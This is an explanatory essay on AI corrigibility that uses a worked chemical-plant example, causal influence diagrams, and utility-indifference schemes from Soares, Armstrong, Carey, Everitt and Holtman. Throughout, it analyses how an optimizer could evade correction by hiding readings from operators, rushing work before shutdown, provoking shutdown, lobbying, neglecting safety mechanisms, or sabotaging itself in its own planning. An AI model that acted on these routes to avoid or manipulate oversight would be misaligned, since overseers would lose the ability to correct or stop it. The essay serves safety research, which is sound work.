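# Whether exempting a correction channel removes the incentive to influence what arrives on it

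## What it means to exempt a correction channel

A correction channel is an input through which people can change what an automated system does while it runs, such as a stop button, a dial, or a line on which an operator types instructions. Some of these systems are optimizers, which choose actions by their expected score on an objective. A correction usually lowers that score, because the designers wrote the objective for some task and the correction interrupts the task. Without further precautions, the optimizer may work against the correction much as it would work against a power cut. An exemption is a design feature that prevents this, so that the correction takes effect and the optimizer does nothing to undo it.

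That leaves the time before the button is pressed. People send corrections because of what they see, which the optimizer's earlier actions affect. Those actions may also affect whether the button still works and whether there is anything left to stop. An optimizer that never resists a correction may therefore still have a reason to prevent corrections from arriving. To tell whether an exemption also removes that reason, it helps to start with the part of the problem that engineers solved long ago.

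### Reference signals and disturbances

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. Turning up the dial and opening a window that lets heat out both create a gap between the setpoint and the measured temperature, and the thermostat reacts to both. But it brings the room to the new temperature when the dial changes, whereas it counteracts the heat loss when the window opens. Control engineers call the dial setting a reference signal, or command signal, and the open window a load disturbance. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019), a lecture given at Lund University, lists reducing the effects of load disturbances and making the output follow command signals among the standard requirements for a controller.

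One piece of arithmetic produces both behaviours. In the basic feedback loop the controller takes the gap between the reference r and the measured output y and multiplies it by a gain C. The process adds the disturbance d and multiplies the sum by its own gain P. Leaving measurement noise aside, this gives

y = PC/(1 + PC) · r + P/(1 + PC) · d

With P = 1 and C = 9, a steady signal gives y = 0.9r + 0.1d, so one unit on the dial (r) moves the output by 0.9 and one unit of disturbance (d) moves it by 0.1. An operator who wants less output can turn down the dial, and the output will fall. If the operator pushes on the valve by hand instead, the loop cancels nine tenths of the effect. Cruise control in cars exempts braking from this cancellation. Pressing the brake switches the controller off, because otherwise it would open the throttle to counter the braking, as it does on a steep hill.

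Exempting a correction channel means treating corrections as references, the inputs that the output should follow. The designer decides which inputs those are, since nothing in the mathematics marks a signal as one to follow or one to reject. *Requirements*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, draws the general control problem in two versions, one with the reference separate and one with the reference listed with the disturbances and noise as external inputs.

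Classing a correction as a reference rather than a measurement helps only if the controller can tell the two apart, so the correction needs its own input. Åström recommends a controller with "two degrees of freedom", which receives the reference and the measurement separately, so that an engineer can set the response to commands without spoiling the response to disturbances. Some devices, such as disk drives, can measure only the error, which is the difference between the reference and the measurement, so their controllers can't receive the two separately.

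The discussion so far covers what happens to a correction after it arrives. In these diagrams, the reference enters from outside, and no line runs back to it from the controller. This is accurate enough for a thermostat, which has no way to persuade the householder not to turn the dial. The difficulty is that an optimizer with a decent model of its surroundings could influence whoever sets its reference, and the diagrams leave out that influence.

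### Acting before the correction arrives

Such an optimizer can *prevent* people from sending a correction or the system from receiving it. A warehouse robot might park a pallet across the door to the room with the stop button. It can *pre-empt* the correction by making it come too late to matter, as when a trading program completes its whole order in the minute before the risk desk opens. Or it can *shape* the correction, changing its content or likelihood by influencing what the senders see, believe or want. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. The bot can steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop.

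A system can shape what arrives on the channel without deceiving anyone. Carey and Everitt also consider a system that makes itself indispensable, so a well-informed person decides against switching it off because doing so would cause real damage.

The wider aim has had a name since Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford. They call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they give an informal definition with four parts:

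1. The system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

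An optimizer that complies with whatever arrives on the channel satisfies the word "tolerates" in the first part, but it may satisfy nothing else on the list. Soares and colleagues also explain why to expect trouble with the rest. An agent that maximizes some function U will usually achieve more U if it keeps maximizing U, so by default it has an incentive to stop its programmers from changing that function, including by deceiving them.

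Carey and Everitt make the gap between complying and not interfering exact. In their model of a shutdown problem, the system makes a first decision, a person then makes a request H (where H = 0 asks for shutdown), the system makes a second decision, and a variable S records whether it has in fact shut down (S = 0). They define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" operator means that somebody sets H from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The condition therefore concerns only what follows a request. The system's first decision could make requests as rare as one in a million without violating it. Carey and Everitt also give a weaker condition, which requires only that a request and a failure to shut down never occur together. A system that blocked every request would meet this weaker condition, because there would be no requests for it to disobey.

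### A plant that always complies

Suppose an optimizer runs a chemical plant and is scored on the number of units each run produces. Operators watch the readings and can correct a run if they dislike what they see. A fixed rule makes the optimizer carry out any correction that arrives, whatever that does to the score. Before each run, the optimizer picks one of three modes.

Open leaves every reading visible and yields 10 units if operators don't correct the run. They correct half of the Open runs. Screened hides some of the readings, which lowers the uncorrected yield to 9 units, and operators correct only one run in ten. A corrected run in either of these modes yields 2 units. Rush finishes the batch before anyone can object, and the haste lowers the yield to 8 units. Operators still correct half of the runs, but the batch is already complete, so the yield stays the same.

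| Mode | Output without correction | Probability of correction | Output with correction | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Screened | 9 | 0.1 | 2 | 8.3 |
| Rush | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |

The expected outputs are 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 for Open, 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 for Screened, and 8 for Rush. The optimizer therefore picks Screened. It will obey every correction it receives, but Screened cuts the number of corrections by four fifths compared with Open.

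If nobody corrected the plant, Open would rank first with 10 units, and hiding readings would only reduce output. Corrections are the only reason Screened can rank higher. If p is the probability that operators correct an Open run, Open has an expected output of 10 − 8p, which beats Screened's 8.3 only when p is below about 0.21. The optimizer therefore leaves its readings visible only when corrections are rare, which is nearly the opposite of what an overseer would want.

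Soares and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They show that an optimizer will choose an action that lowers its task score but makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button, whenever the score after a press is below a certain threshold. We can calculate that threshold for the choice between Open and Screened. If a corrected run scored c, Open would be worth 5 + 0.5c and Screened 8.1 + 0.1c, which are equal at c = 7.75. The actual score for a corrected run is 2, far below the threshold.

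The obvious repair is to forbid hiding readings. The optimizer then compares 6 with 8 and picks Rush. The designer can forbid that too, and in a plant with three modes no other workaround remains. An optimizer with many more options will have other ways to get the same result, including some the designer did not think to forbid. Soares and colleagues make this argument against adding penalties for deception to the objective. They argue that as long as the incentive remains, a penalty gives the system reason to look for ways of affecting the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the definition of "deception". They consider such a search dangerous even if it is expected to fail, and would rather design a system in which the incentive never arises.

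An ordinary inspection would not reveal the problem either. An inspector who sent test corrections to the plant would find that it complied every time in Open and in Screened, and in Rush too if stopping after the batch is complete counts as stopping. Åström gives an example from control engineering of a loop whose output follows a change in the reference smoothly but diverges without limit under a small steady load disturbance. He concludes that all of a system's responses need to be examined, and compliance with corrections is only one of the plant's responses.

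### Control incentives

The plant is small enough to solve by hand. For larger systems, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a method based on causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows never form a loop. The nodes are decisions, utilities (the components of the score) and any other relevant variables. An arrow shows direct causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision shows what information is available when the optimizer decides. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows.

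The diagram for the plant has a chain and a shortcut:

mode → readings → correction → output

mode → output

Here the mode is the decision and the output is the utility. The shortcut represents the units lost by hiding or hurrying, and the chain everything the optimizer gains from influencing its operators.

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* (control incentive for short) on a variable as a reason to influence that variable because doing so raises the optimizer's score through it. Their formal test compares the expected score of the best action with what it would be if the variable took the value it would have had under some other action, while the best action kept its remaining effects. There is a control incentive if the two scores differ for every optimal policy. In the plant, if the mode stays at Screened but corrections arrive as often as under Open, the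 expected output drops from 8.3 to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. The optimizer gains those 2.8 units entirely through the correction.

An agent has a control incentive on something only if it can influence that thing and would benefit from doing so. The plant would also gain from cheaper raw materials, but if nothing it does can change the price, it has no control incentive on the price. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) criticised an earlier definition because it counted events that the agent could not bring about and so overstated the incentives behind its behaviour.

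One can often apply the method without knowing the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. If no path runs from the decision to the variable, the action cannot affect the variable, and if none runs from the variable to a utility node, the variable cannot affect the score, so in either case the swap changes nothing. They also show that when the full path exists, one can always choose numbers that produce an incentive, for instance by having each node on the path copy the value of the one before. A missing path therefore rules out a control incentive whatever the numbers are, while the presence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

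For a correction channel, the path from the optimizer's actions through corrections to its score is hard to avoid, because the designer wants informed operators and an obedient optimizer. Actions affect corrections because operators look at what the plant does before they decide. Corrections affect the score because the optimizer obeys them, which changes what the plant does next and therefore how much it makes. Hiding the plant's behavior from the operators would break the path, and so would having the optimizer ignore their corrections. Designs that try to keep the operators informed and the optimizer obedient have to change the objective or the planning instead. Utility indifference, for example, compensates the optimizer so that its expected score is the same with or without a correction. Causal indifference has it plan as if the correction were set from outside, ignoring its own effect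 on it.

An analysis that considers only the correction signal can miss pre-emption, as Rush shows. When Screened is unavailable, Rush is the best mode. A Rush run yields 8 units however often operators correct it, so applying the swap to the correction does not change the expected score, and by the formal definition there is no control incentive on the correction. Yet the optimizer gives up two units of output only because corrections occur. Rush removes the correction's effect without changing the correction itself. To capture this, the diagram needs another node, such as whether the correction arrives while the run can still change.

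### Side effects

A control incentive is a reason to influence the channel, but an optimizer can influence the channel without having one. Suppose its score no longer depends on corrections, and it diverts electricity from half of its sensors to its pumps to make slightly more product. The operators now see less and correct less often. The optimizer gains nothing from the missing corrections, so it has no control incentive, but the operators are as badly informed as if it had hidden the readings on purpose. Influence that results from an action chosen for other reasons is called a side effect.

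Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), defines an *impact incentive* on a variable as present when every optimal policy moves the variable away from some baseline by more than a set amount, whether or not the movement helps the score. A diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path runs through the variable to the score. An exemption that removes the path from correction to score therefore removes the control incentive but can leave the impact unchanged. Carey gives the example of a video recommender that earns points for clicks. A designer can change it so that influencing the user's opinions earns nothing, but it will keep showing the most persuasive videos if those are also the ones the user would have clicked on anyway. Such designs work only when the variable is robust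 to unintentional influence, and Carey calls it an open question when that holds.

Carey points out that penalizing the impact directly creates a control incentive of its own, because the optimizer then has a reason to hold the variable near its baseline. On a correction channel, this incentive could suppress needed corrections. For example, a plant that lost points whenever its correction rate differed from one half would have a reason to keep the rate at one half even on a day when every run deserved correction.

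Operators in the control room may be unable to tell a reading hidden on purpose from a sensor without power. A test for intention can separate them, at least in principle. In Carey's version, the agent intended to influence a variable if some rejected action would have done at least as well had it come with the chosen action's effect on that variable. With the low correction rate of Screened, Open would have yielded 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 units, more than the 8.3 from Screened. Screened is therefore the better choice only because of its effect on corrections. In the case of the diverted electricity, a lower correction rate would not have improved the result of the rejected action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy, from control incentives, which concern whether optimal policies gain or lose by influencing the variable.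 It also shows that the two share a graphical criterion. Carey adds that intention depends on what the agent believes about the world, whereas a control incentive depends on how the world is.

A favourable diagram is reliable only if the person drawing it knows the causal relationships. A designer who forgot the arrow from mode to readings would wrongly clear the plant. Everitt and colleagues note that the method also cannot compare the strength of different incentives. Carey describes a harder case, a system that learns to estimate the reward each action leads to and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If one draws the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, the future state of its surroundings lies on a path to the score, and a control incentive on that state is possible. If one draws only the inner step that picks the highest estimate, the same influence counts as a side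 effect. The physical system is the same in both drawings, and any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the objective. It seems safest to use the distinction between control incentive and side effect as a guide to which repair might work, and to keep assessing the total influence.

### Questions for the designer

Anyone who has to design an exemption, or judge one, needs answers to the following.

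1. Which inputs count as corrections, and does the optimizer receive them separately from disturbances? People may pull a plug as well as type an instruction.
2. What does the optimizer score after a correction, compared with what it expects to score without one? Too low a figure gives it reason to avoid corrections. Soares and colleagues prove that too high a figure gives it reason to provoke them.
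3. By what routes can its earlier actions reach the correction, the moment when the correction arrives, or the difference that the correction makes?
4. Does it have any reason to keep the channel in working order? An optimizer with no stake in its corrections may have no stake in repairing a broken button.
5. What happens when it builds or hires other systems to do part of the work? Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down as well.
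6. Which side effects on the channel remain, and would anybody notice them?
7. What does the guarantee assume about the people? Carey and Everitt's main result relies on vigilance, the condition that people ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing is worse than stopping. A designer has to find out whether securing this takes a human model, meaning a representation of what people believe, want or decide, or whether a bare record of when signals arrive will do.
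8. Where can a tester get in? Bernhardsson and Åström advise engineers to build equipment with access points, so that they can check the requirements by experiment. For a correction channel this would mean being able to set the correction from outside, and also being able to record what the optimizer does in the time before one is due.

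## Compensating the optimizer for being corrected

In the chemical plant, the optimizer hides readings because a corrected run scores 2 and an uncorrected one scores 9 or 10. The designer defines the score, however, and could add points to make up for the output lost to a correction. This is the idea behind utility indifference, but it is difficult to add the right number of points.

### A fixed payoff

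The simplest compensation is a fixed score c for every corrected run, whatever the plant has produced by then. Rush is then never the best choice, because it is worth 4 + 0.5c, one unit less than Open's 5 + 0.5c. Screened still scores higher than Open whenever c is below 7.75.

Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues gives the general formula for this threshold. Suppose a manipulative action scores v if no correction comes, χ less than the default action, and lowers the probability of a correction by δ. If the default action escapes correction with probability q, the optimizer manipulates whenever

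c < v − qχ/δ

For Screened, the right-hand side is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75.

Theorem 2 covers the reverse case. Suppose the plant has a fourth mode, Provoke, which makes harmless readings look alarming. The effort lowers the uncorrected yield to 9 units, and operators correct nine runs in ten. Provoke is worth 0.9 + 0.9c, which exceeds Open's value once c passes 9 + (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 10.25. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because a system that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it.

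*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that a system never bring about its own correction, since it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That argument applies to an honest warning but not to Provoke, which is rewarded just as much when nothing is wrong.

The plant leaves its readings alone when the fixed payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. The range is this wide only because influence lowers the optimizer's score by a whole unit. If hiding and provoking each lower the score by χ units, the limits are 10 − 2.25χ and 10 + 0.25χ. When χ is 0.1, they are 9.775 and 10.025, and as χ approaches zero, only 10 is safe. The optimizer weighs this loss against the gap between its corrected and uncorrected scores, so when the loss is small, even a small gap makes influence worthwhile. A more capable optimizer will presumably find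 ways to influence people with a smaller loss, so a fixed payoff would then be least reliable for the most capable optimizers, where reliability matters most.

The designer could set c to exactly 10, the best score available without a correction. Soares and colleagues do this in their simplest case, but they point out that the right value changes with the system's circumstances. Suppose a new catalyst adds 3 units to every uncorrected run. With c still at 10, Open is worth 11.5 and Screened 11.8, so the plant hides its readings again. If a worn pump instead removes 3 units, Provoke is worth 9.6 and Open only 8.5.

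*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows the same sensitivity in a simulated car factory. The factory's optimizer scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, people press a button to end petrol production, and from then on a petrol car scores −2. In any step, the optimizer can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the score for electric cars built after the press. At 1.5 the optimizer lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Of the values tried, only 2.0, the old score for a petrol car, produced no lobbying.

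### An adjusting payoff

The designer doesn't have to know the right figure in advance, because the optimizer can calculate it. Holtman credits this insight to Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). Soares and colleagues work it out for a system that takes a first action a, observes whether a correction has arrived, and then takes a second action. Write U_N for its score on the task objective and U_S for its score on the corrected objective. Without a correction the system receives U_N. With one it receives U_S + f(a), where

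f(a) = E[U_N | no correction; a] − E[U_S | correction; a]

Each E is the score the optimizer expects in the stated case after taking action a. The first term adds the score it would have expected without a correction, and the second subtracts the score it expects under the corrected objective.

Since f depends only on the first action, it is fixed by the time a correction arrives, and the second action can raise the total only by raising U_S. The optimizer therefore complies as if the corrected objective were its only one (Theorem 3).

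Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Let p be the probability of a correction after action a, and let v(a) stand for E[U_N | no correction; a]. The expected total is

(1 − p) · v(a) + p · (E[U_S | correction; a] + f(a))

= (1 − p) · v(a) + p · v(a)

= v(a)

The two U_S terms cancel, and then p drops out. The optimizer therefore prefers whichever of two actions has the higher v, and it will not give up any v to make a correction more or less likely.

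For the plant, take the corrected objective to be the output of a corrected run. The figures become:

| Mode | Output without correction | Output with correction | Payment f | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Screened | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Provoke | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Rush | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Open now scores highest. Neither Screened's low correction rate nor Provoke's high one raises the score any longer, and Rush gains nothing by finishing early to avoid correction, because correction carries no penalty.

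The same kind of compensating reward can be used when a change of objective is scheduled. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot is scored on both jobs, it does best by giving everybody a wristband, which has an expected reward of 0.99, compared with roughly 0.5 for judging ages as well as it can. The paper adds a compensating reward when the robot changes jobs. This cancels the reward the robot expects from the bar and replaces it with what the robot would have expected from continuing at the door. The robot then judges ages properly and still serves drinks to people with wristbands.

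Before a correction, though, the optimizer chooses its first action exactly as an optimizer of the task objective would if it were certain that no correction was coming (Theorem 5). This affects only its choices, so its forecasts can still be perfectly accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief" and explain it with a bet. If an agent receives the same reward on heads whatever it bets, it will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet changes its reward only if the coin lands tails.

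Compensating the optimizer can be wasteful. Holtman let a compensated version of the car factory stop work for one step to build a faster petrol line. It did so even in the sixth step, although it could predict that people would end petrol production right after that step, and it never used the new line.

### Good news and bad news

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove their result about effective disbelief only for events whose probability the agent cannot affect, and an agent can usually affect the probability of a correction. Theorem 4 shows that the optimizer will not sacrifice anything to change how often corrections arrive, but it does not cover which outcomes those corrections accompany.

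Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss. The task objective gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so an optimizer that only watches expects 5. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task score given no press is 10. After a press, the compensation is also 10. The optimizer therefore values building the arm at 10 and watching at 5, although the arm doesn't affect the coin.

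The trick works however unlikely the best outcome is. The optimizer can arrange for the button to be pressed in every other case and still expect the best outcome's score, so it has reason to take wild gambles. If it can't reach the button, it can commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button for it.

Good news creates the opposite motive. Suppose half the Open batches react strongly and yield 14 units while the other half yield 6, for an average of 10. The table above holds if operators correct both kinds equally often. But suppose they stop all the strong batches and none of the weak ones, because a strong reaction strains the vessel. They still correct half the runs, but every uncorrected run is weak, so Open is worth only 6. If hiding the readings leaves operators unable to tell strong batches from weak ones, Screened is still worth 9, so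 the plant hides its readings again despite full compensation.

I expect this pattern to be common, because an unusually high score on a flawed objective is often the first sign of the flaw.

 

Soares and colleagues draw the same conclusion about people. If people tend to stop the system after something it scores as very good news, it has an incentive to modify them to remove that tendency.

Giving the two objectives fixed weights does not help either. The Arbital article *Utility indifference* considers an optimizer that always gives the task objective a weight of 75% and the corrected objective 25%, whatever the real chance that the button is pressed. Such an optimizer would act as if buying a lottery ticket and committing to press the button if the ticket lost gave it a 75% chance of winning.

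Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good an outcome they indicate. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this behaviour, and causal indifference uses that kind of reasoning.

### Nothing spent on staying correctable

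They are less hopeful about another failure, which comes from the term that f subtracts. Suppose the plant has an emergency valve, and maintaining it reduces output by 0.01 units per run. If operators correct a run and the valve fails, chemicals spill, which the corrected objective scores at −1,000. With maintenance, an Open run is worth 9.99. Without it, the uncorrected output is 10, and the payment after a correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010. A spill then scores −1,000 + 1,010 = 10, so neglecting the valve is worth 10 whether or not a correction arrives, and the optimizer neglects it. By Theorem 3, the optimizer will still do its best to comply with a correction, but the valve will not work.

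Theorem 6 states that, in general, the optimizer prefers an action that is even slightly better on the task objective, however much worse it is on the corrected objective. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not write the software to stop the machines when someone presses the button if doing so were even slightly inconvenient.

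This follows from what the designers asked for. An optimizer that behaves before a correction exactly as if none were coming has no reason to maintain a working valve. Requiring it to stay correctable no matter what resources that takes would also be unwise, since it might then use large amounts of them to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how many resources a system should devote to staying correctable.

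Carey and Everitt give conditions under which utility indifference works. Whatever the optimizer did earlier, it must still be able to obey, including by shutting down any subagents. It must give some probability to every instruction it might receive, and caution must not reduce the utility it can achieve. The main condition is that every first action that is best for the task when no shutdown request comes must also leave people vigilant, so that they ask for shutdown when they should. Compensation does not ensure this. It removes a reason to mislead people, but the guarantee still depends on the task giving the optimizer no other reason to leave them uninformed.

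The corrective reward may not last, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They propose subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new objective, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the corrective reward.

### Armstrong's original offset

The first version of the idea avoids the coin-toss problem but has a drawback. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, watched by a person with a detonator. An AI that cared about the explosives would try to take control of them or of the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to one chance event X inside the detonator, such as a quantum measurement. The explosives go off if X = 1 but not if X = 0, and the designers make X = 1 very likely.

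The method sorts possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. In each group, let U(E₁) be the AI's expected utility if X = 1 and U(E₀) its expected utility if X = 0. Every world with X = 1 then receives the adjusted utility

u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Within each group, the two outcomes are now worth the same on average, and Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X do not depend on the probability that X = 1.

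In the online discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a commenter proposed a lottery as a counterexample. The agent buys a ticket and arranges to be killed if the ticket loses, so that indifference will give it a winner's utility. Armstrong replied that by the time X happens the ticket has already lost, whether or not the explosives go off. The adjustment therefore gives the agent the utility of a loser who survives, and the commenter accepted this. The formula for f(a) lacks this protection because it compares runs with a correction to runs without one, which may have quite different histories.

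The drawback is that X has to be truly random and beyond the AI's influence. Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement partly because this keeps the probability constant. Randomness also matters for the arithmetic, because if the AI worked out that X = 0 was impossible, the adjustment would require dividing zero by zero.

A later note, *Indifference utility functions*, applies the idea to a button. When people press it, the optimizer's objective usually changes, but there is a small chance that the change fails. The payment is the expected task score given a press *and a failed change*, minus the expected corrected score given a press and a successful change. In the coin-toss example, an arm that presses the button after tails is now worth 5, the same as watching. The optimizer would still have tails if the change failed, so the payment brings its score only to 0.

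But the optimizer now plans for a world in which people press the button and nothing happens, and those people will probably try something else. A second commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* raised this objection to the explosives, noting that the observer might also be able to call the power plant. The AI would therefore still avoid causing alarm and appear cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might then make little difference, though they could gain some time if the AI dealt with the other countermeasures first.

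The main objection to the 2010 offset, described on Arbital, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. The offset subtracts the corrected objective. Over a series of decisions, an AI that keeps using its present offset will disapprove of its future versions, which will use different ones. If it instead takes the future offsets into account, any damage to its performance under the corrected objective increases its bonus, and an AI able to modify itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function, which is the same problem as the neglected valve. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's 2015 version avoids this failure but still leads agents to act as if they had incorrect beliefs and to take bad gambles.

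### Going round the button

Compensation can also come too late. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studies systems that learn what a person values from that person's instructions. In the basic game, the system can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In one game out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system scores the −50 outcome as a large gain. The error coincides with a risky option worth −50 in 5% of games. These games contribute −2.5 to the person's average payoff, which is enough to make it negative.

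Carey then places a shutdown button on the way to the risky option. A system that always obeys the button lets the person stop it in time, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But if there is a route around the button, the faulty system takes it. Carey therefore compensates the system for shutting down by giving it the reward it would have expected when it reached the button. If the detour slightly lowers the system's reward, it stays on the main path and the person can stop it. But if the detour adds even a little reward, perhaps because the system can use the button's hardware for something else, it takes the detour, and no instructions from the person can make the expected value positive.

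The compensation makes the system indifferent between shutting down and continuing once it has reached the button, but by then it has already decided whether to go there. Compensating it earlier, so that shutting down is worth as much to it as the detour, would make it exactly indifferent, and its choice of action would often be undefined. Letting the person break ties doesn't solve this. Carey points out that the system would be indifferent whenever shutdown was possible, so the person would make all those decisions and the system would have no real autonomy.

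Holtman found the same sensitivity to small incentives in the car factory. The compensated optimizer neither pressed nor disabled the button when either action would cut that step's production by 1%. When either action would raise production by 1%, it did one or the other, with no preference between them.

Engineers can at least make interference difficult. Holtman suggests a system that keeps working on its task only while it receives regular permission messages signed with a secret key. People stop it by no longer sending the messages. To disable this stop button, the system would have to forge them by breaking the encryption or stealing the key. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the exemption depend on ordinary security, and the compensation only removes the system's motive to spend resources on an attack.

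### Holtman's variant

Holtman keeps the general form of the payment and changes when the optimizer calculates it. The formula of Soares and colleagues goes back to the action before the correction and asks what would have followed if no correction had come. Holtman's starts from the state of the world at the moment when people press the button:

f = V_N − V_S

V_N is the total the optimizer could expect from this state onwards if it continued with the task objective, and V_S is the total it could expect under the corrected objective.

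Compensating the optimizer eliminated lobbying in Holtman's simulated factory. This held at every lobbying strength tested, with one action moving the button press by anything from 0.2 to 5 time steps. People always pressed the button after the sixth step.

The earlier formula did badly in the same factory. The optimizer could predict with certainty that a press was coming, so the expected score given no press was undefined, much as Armstrong had feared. When Holtman set undefined values to zero, the optimizer lobbied to delay the press. Dropping the conditions from the formula helped when lobbying was weak. When lobbying was strong, the optimizer lobbied for an earlier press, because the formula replayed the optimizer's last action. A step spent lobbying still produced nine petrol cars, worth 2 each under the task objective and −2 each under the corrected one, so subtracting the second total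 from the first gave a bonus of 36.

Holtman also simulated the mechanical arm. The optimizer could gamble one step's production on double or nothing, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. Under the earlier formula, it gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, down to 0.3. With the new compensation, it refused below 0.5, was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled above that. The compensation does not cover a loss, because the loss is already part of the state from which V_N starts. The optimizer still builds the arm when the odds are good, because doing so takes no resources in this simulation. Holtman expects it to leave the arm out if building it takes resources and the same gamble is available without it.

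The optimizer also has some reason to protect its corrected objective. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world and can change. Soares and colleagues treated it as fixed, and Holtman attributes their negative conclusion partly to that assumption. The optimizer avoids rewriting its corrected objective in ways that would alter its later behaviour, because doing so would score worse by its present standard.

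A large enough bribe can overcome this protection. Holtman tested this by having an outsider offer free petrol cars in return for deleting the compensation. The optimizer refused four cars and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. If the penalty is too large, the optimizer may devote a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who makes even a weak threat to alter it.

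Protecting the objective does not ensure that the optimizer protects the means to carry it out. In another run, a physical process was going to disable electric car production after the press, and preventing this meant giving up one petrol car. The compensated optimizer would not give up the car. Holtman had to add a separate penalty that applies whenever the expected score under the corrected objective falls below a minimum. With that penalty, the optimizer gave up the car to preserve electric car production, and it stopped building assembly lines that it could not shut down. It would still build an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, because the corrected objective counted finished cars.

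Holtman also tried giving the optimizer only 90% of the compensation. No extra penalty was then needed to keep it from building an unstoppable line, but it began to lobby again, though weakly. A small stake in what happens after a correction gives the optimizer a reason both to prepare for the correction and to influence when it comes.

The proof that the optimizer switches objectives as intended assumes three things: the optimizer can always keep its reward function intact, reward calculations don't depend on which reward function is installed, and the physics of the surrounding world doesn't depend on it either. While trying to drop the last assumption, Holtman discovered a failure called virtual self-sabotage. The optimizer builds a device that disrupts electric car production if it detects that the corrected objective is installed without the compensation. After a real press the device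 stays idle, because the installed reward function includes the compensation. But the device activates in the imagined world that the optimizer uses to calculate V_S. This lowers V_S and so raises the compensation, again because of the minus sign that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein warned about. The optimizer loses nothing by building the device, and it then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the compensation sooner.

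Holtman's improved formula calculates V_S without installing the corrected objective in the simulated world, so the device has nothing to detect and only the first assumption is needed. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) says that Holtman's approach has much the same problem as an earlier method, which works only if the agent and its shutdown signals are left out of the model. This seems too strong a criticism of Holtman's model, since its simulated world includes both the reward function and the button. It fits the improved formula better, because that formula moves part of the calculation out of the simulated world.

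Holtman also warns that an optimizer can provably meet all the requirements on the list and still influence people as a side effect of pursuing its task, which Holtman calls "lobbying for other reasons".

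## Making the optimizer plan as if it could not affect the correction

Compensation fails in the coin toss because it depends on the score the optimizer expects *given that* no correction arrives. Causal indifference replaces this condition with an intervention, so the optimizer plans as if somebody outside the system had set the correction, regardless of what the optimizer had done beforehand.

### Observing a correction and setting one

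In the plant where operators stop every strong batch, an uncorrected Open run is always a weak one, with 6 units instead of 14. But suppose an engineer disconnects the correction line before the run starts. No correction can arrive now either, yet this says nothing about the batch, which is as likely to be strong as weak:

E[output | no correction] = 6

E[output | do(no correction)] = 10

Screened is worth 9 on both calculations, so an optimizer that conditions on the missing correction hides its readings, while one that sets the correction by intervention leaves them visible. The second optimizer also has no reason to use the mechanical arm, because if somebody fixes the button in the unpressed position, the coin is worth 5 with or without the arm.

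Carey and Everitt write causal indifference as the choice of a policy π that maximizes

E^π[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E^π[R_S | do(H = 0)]

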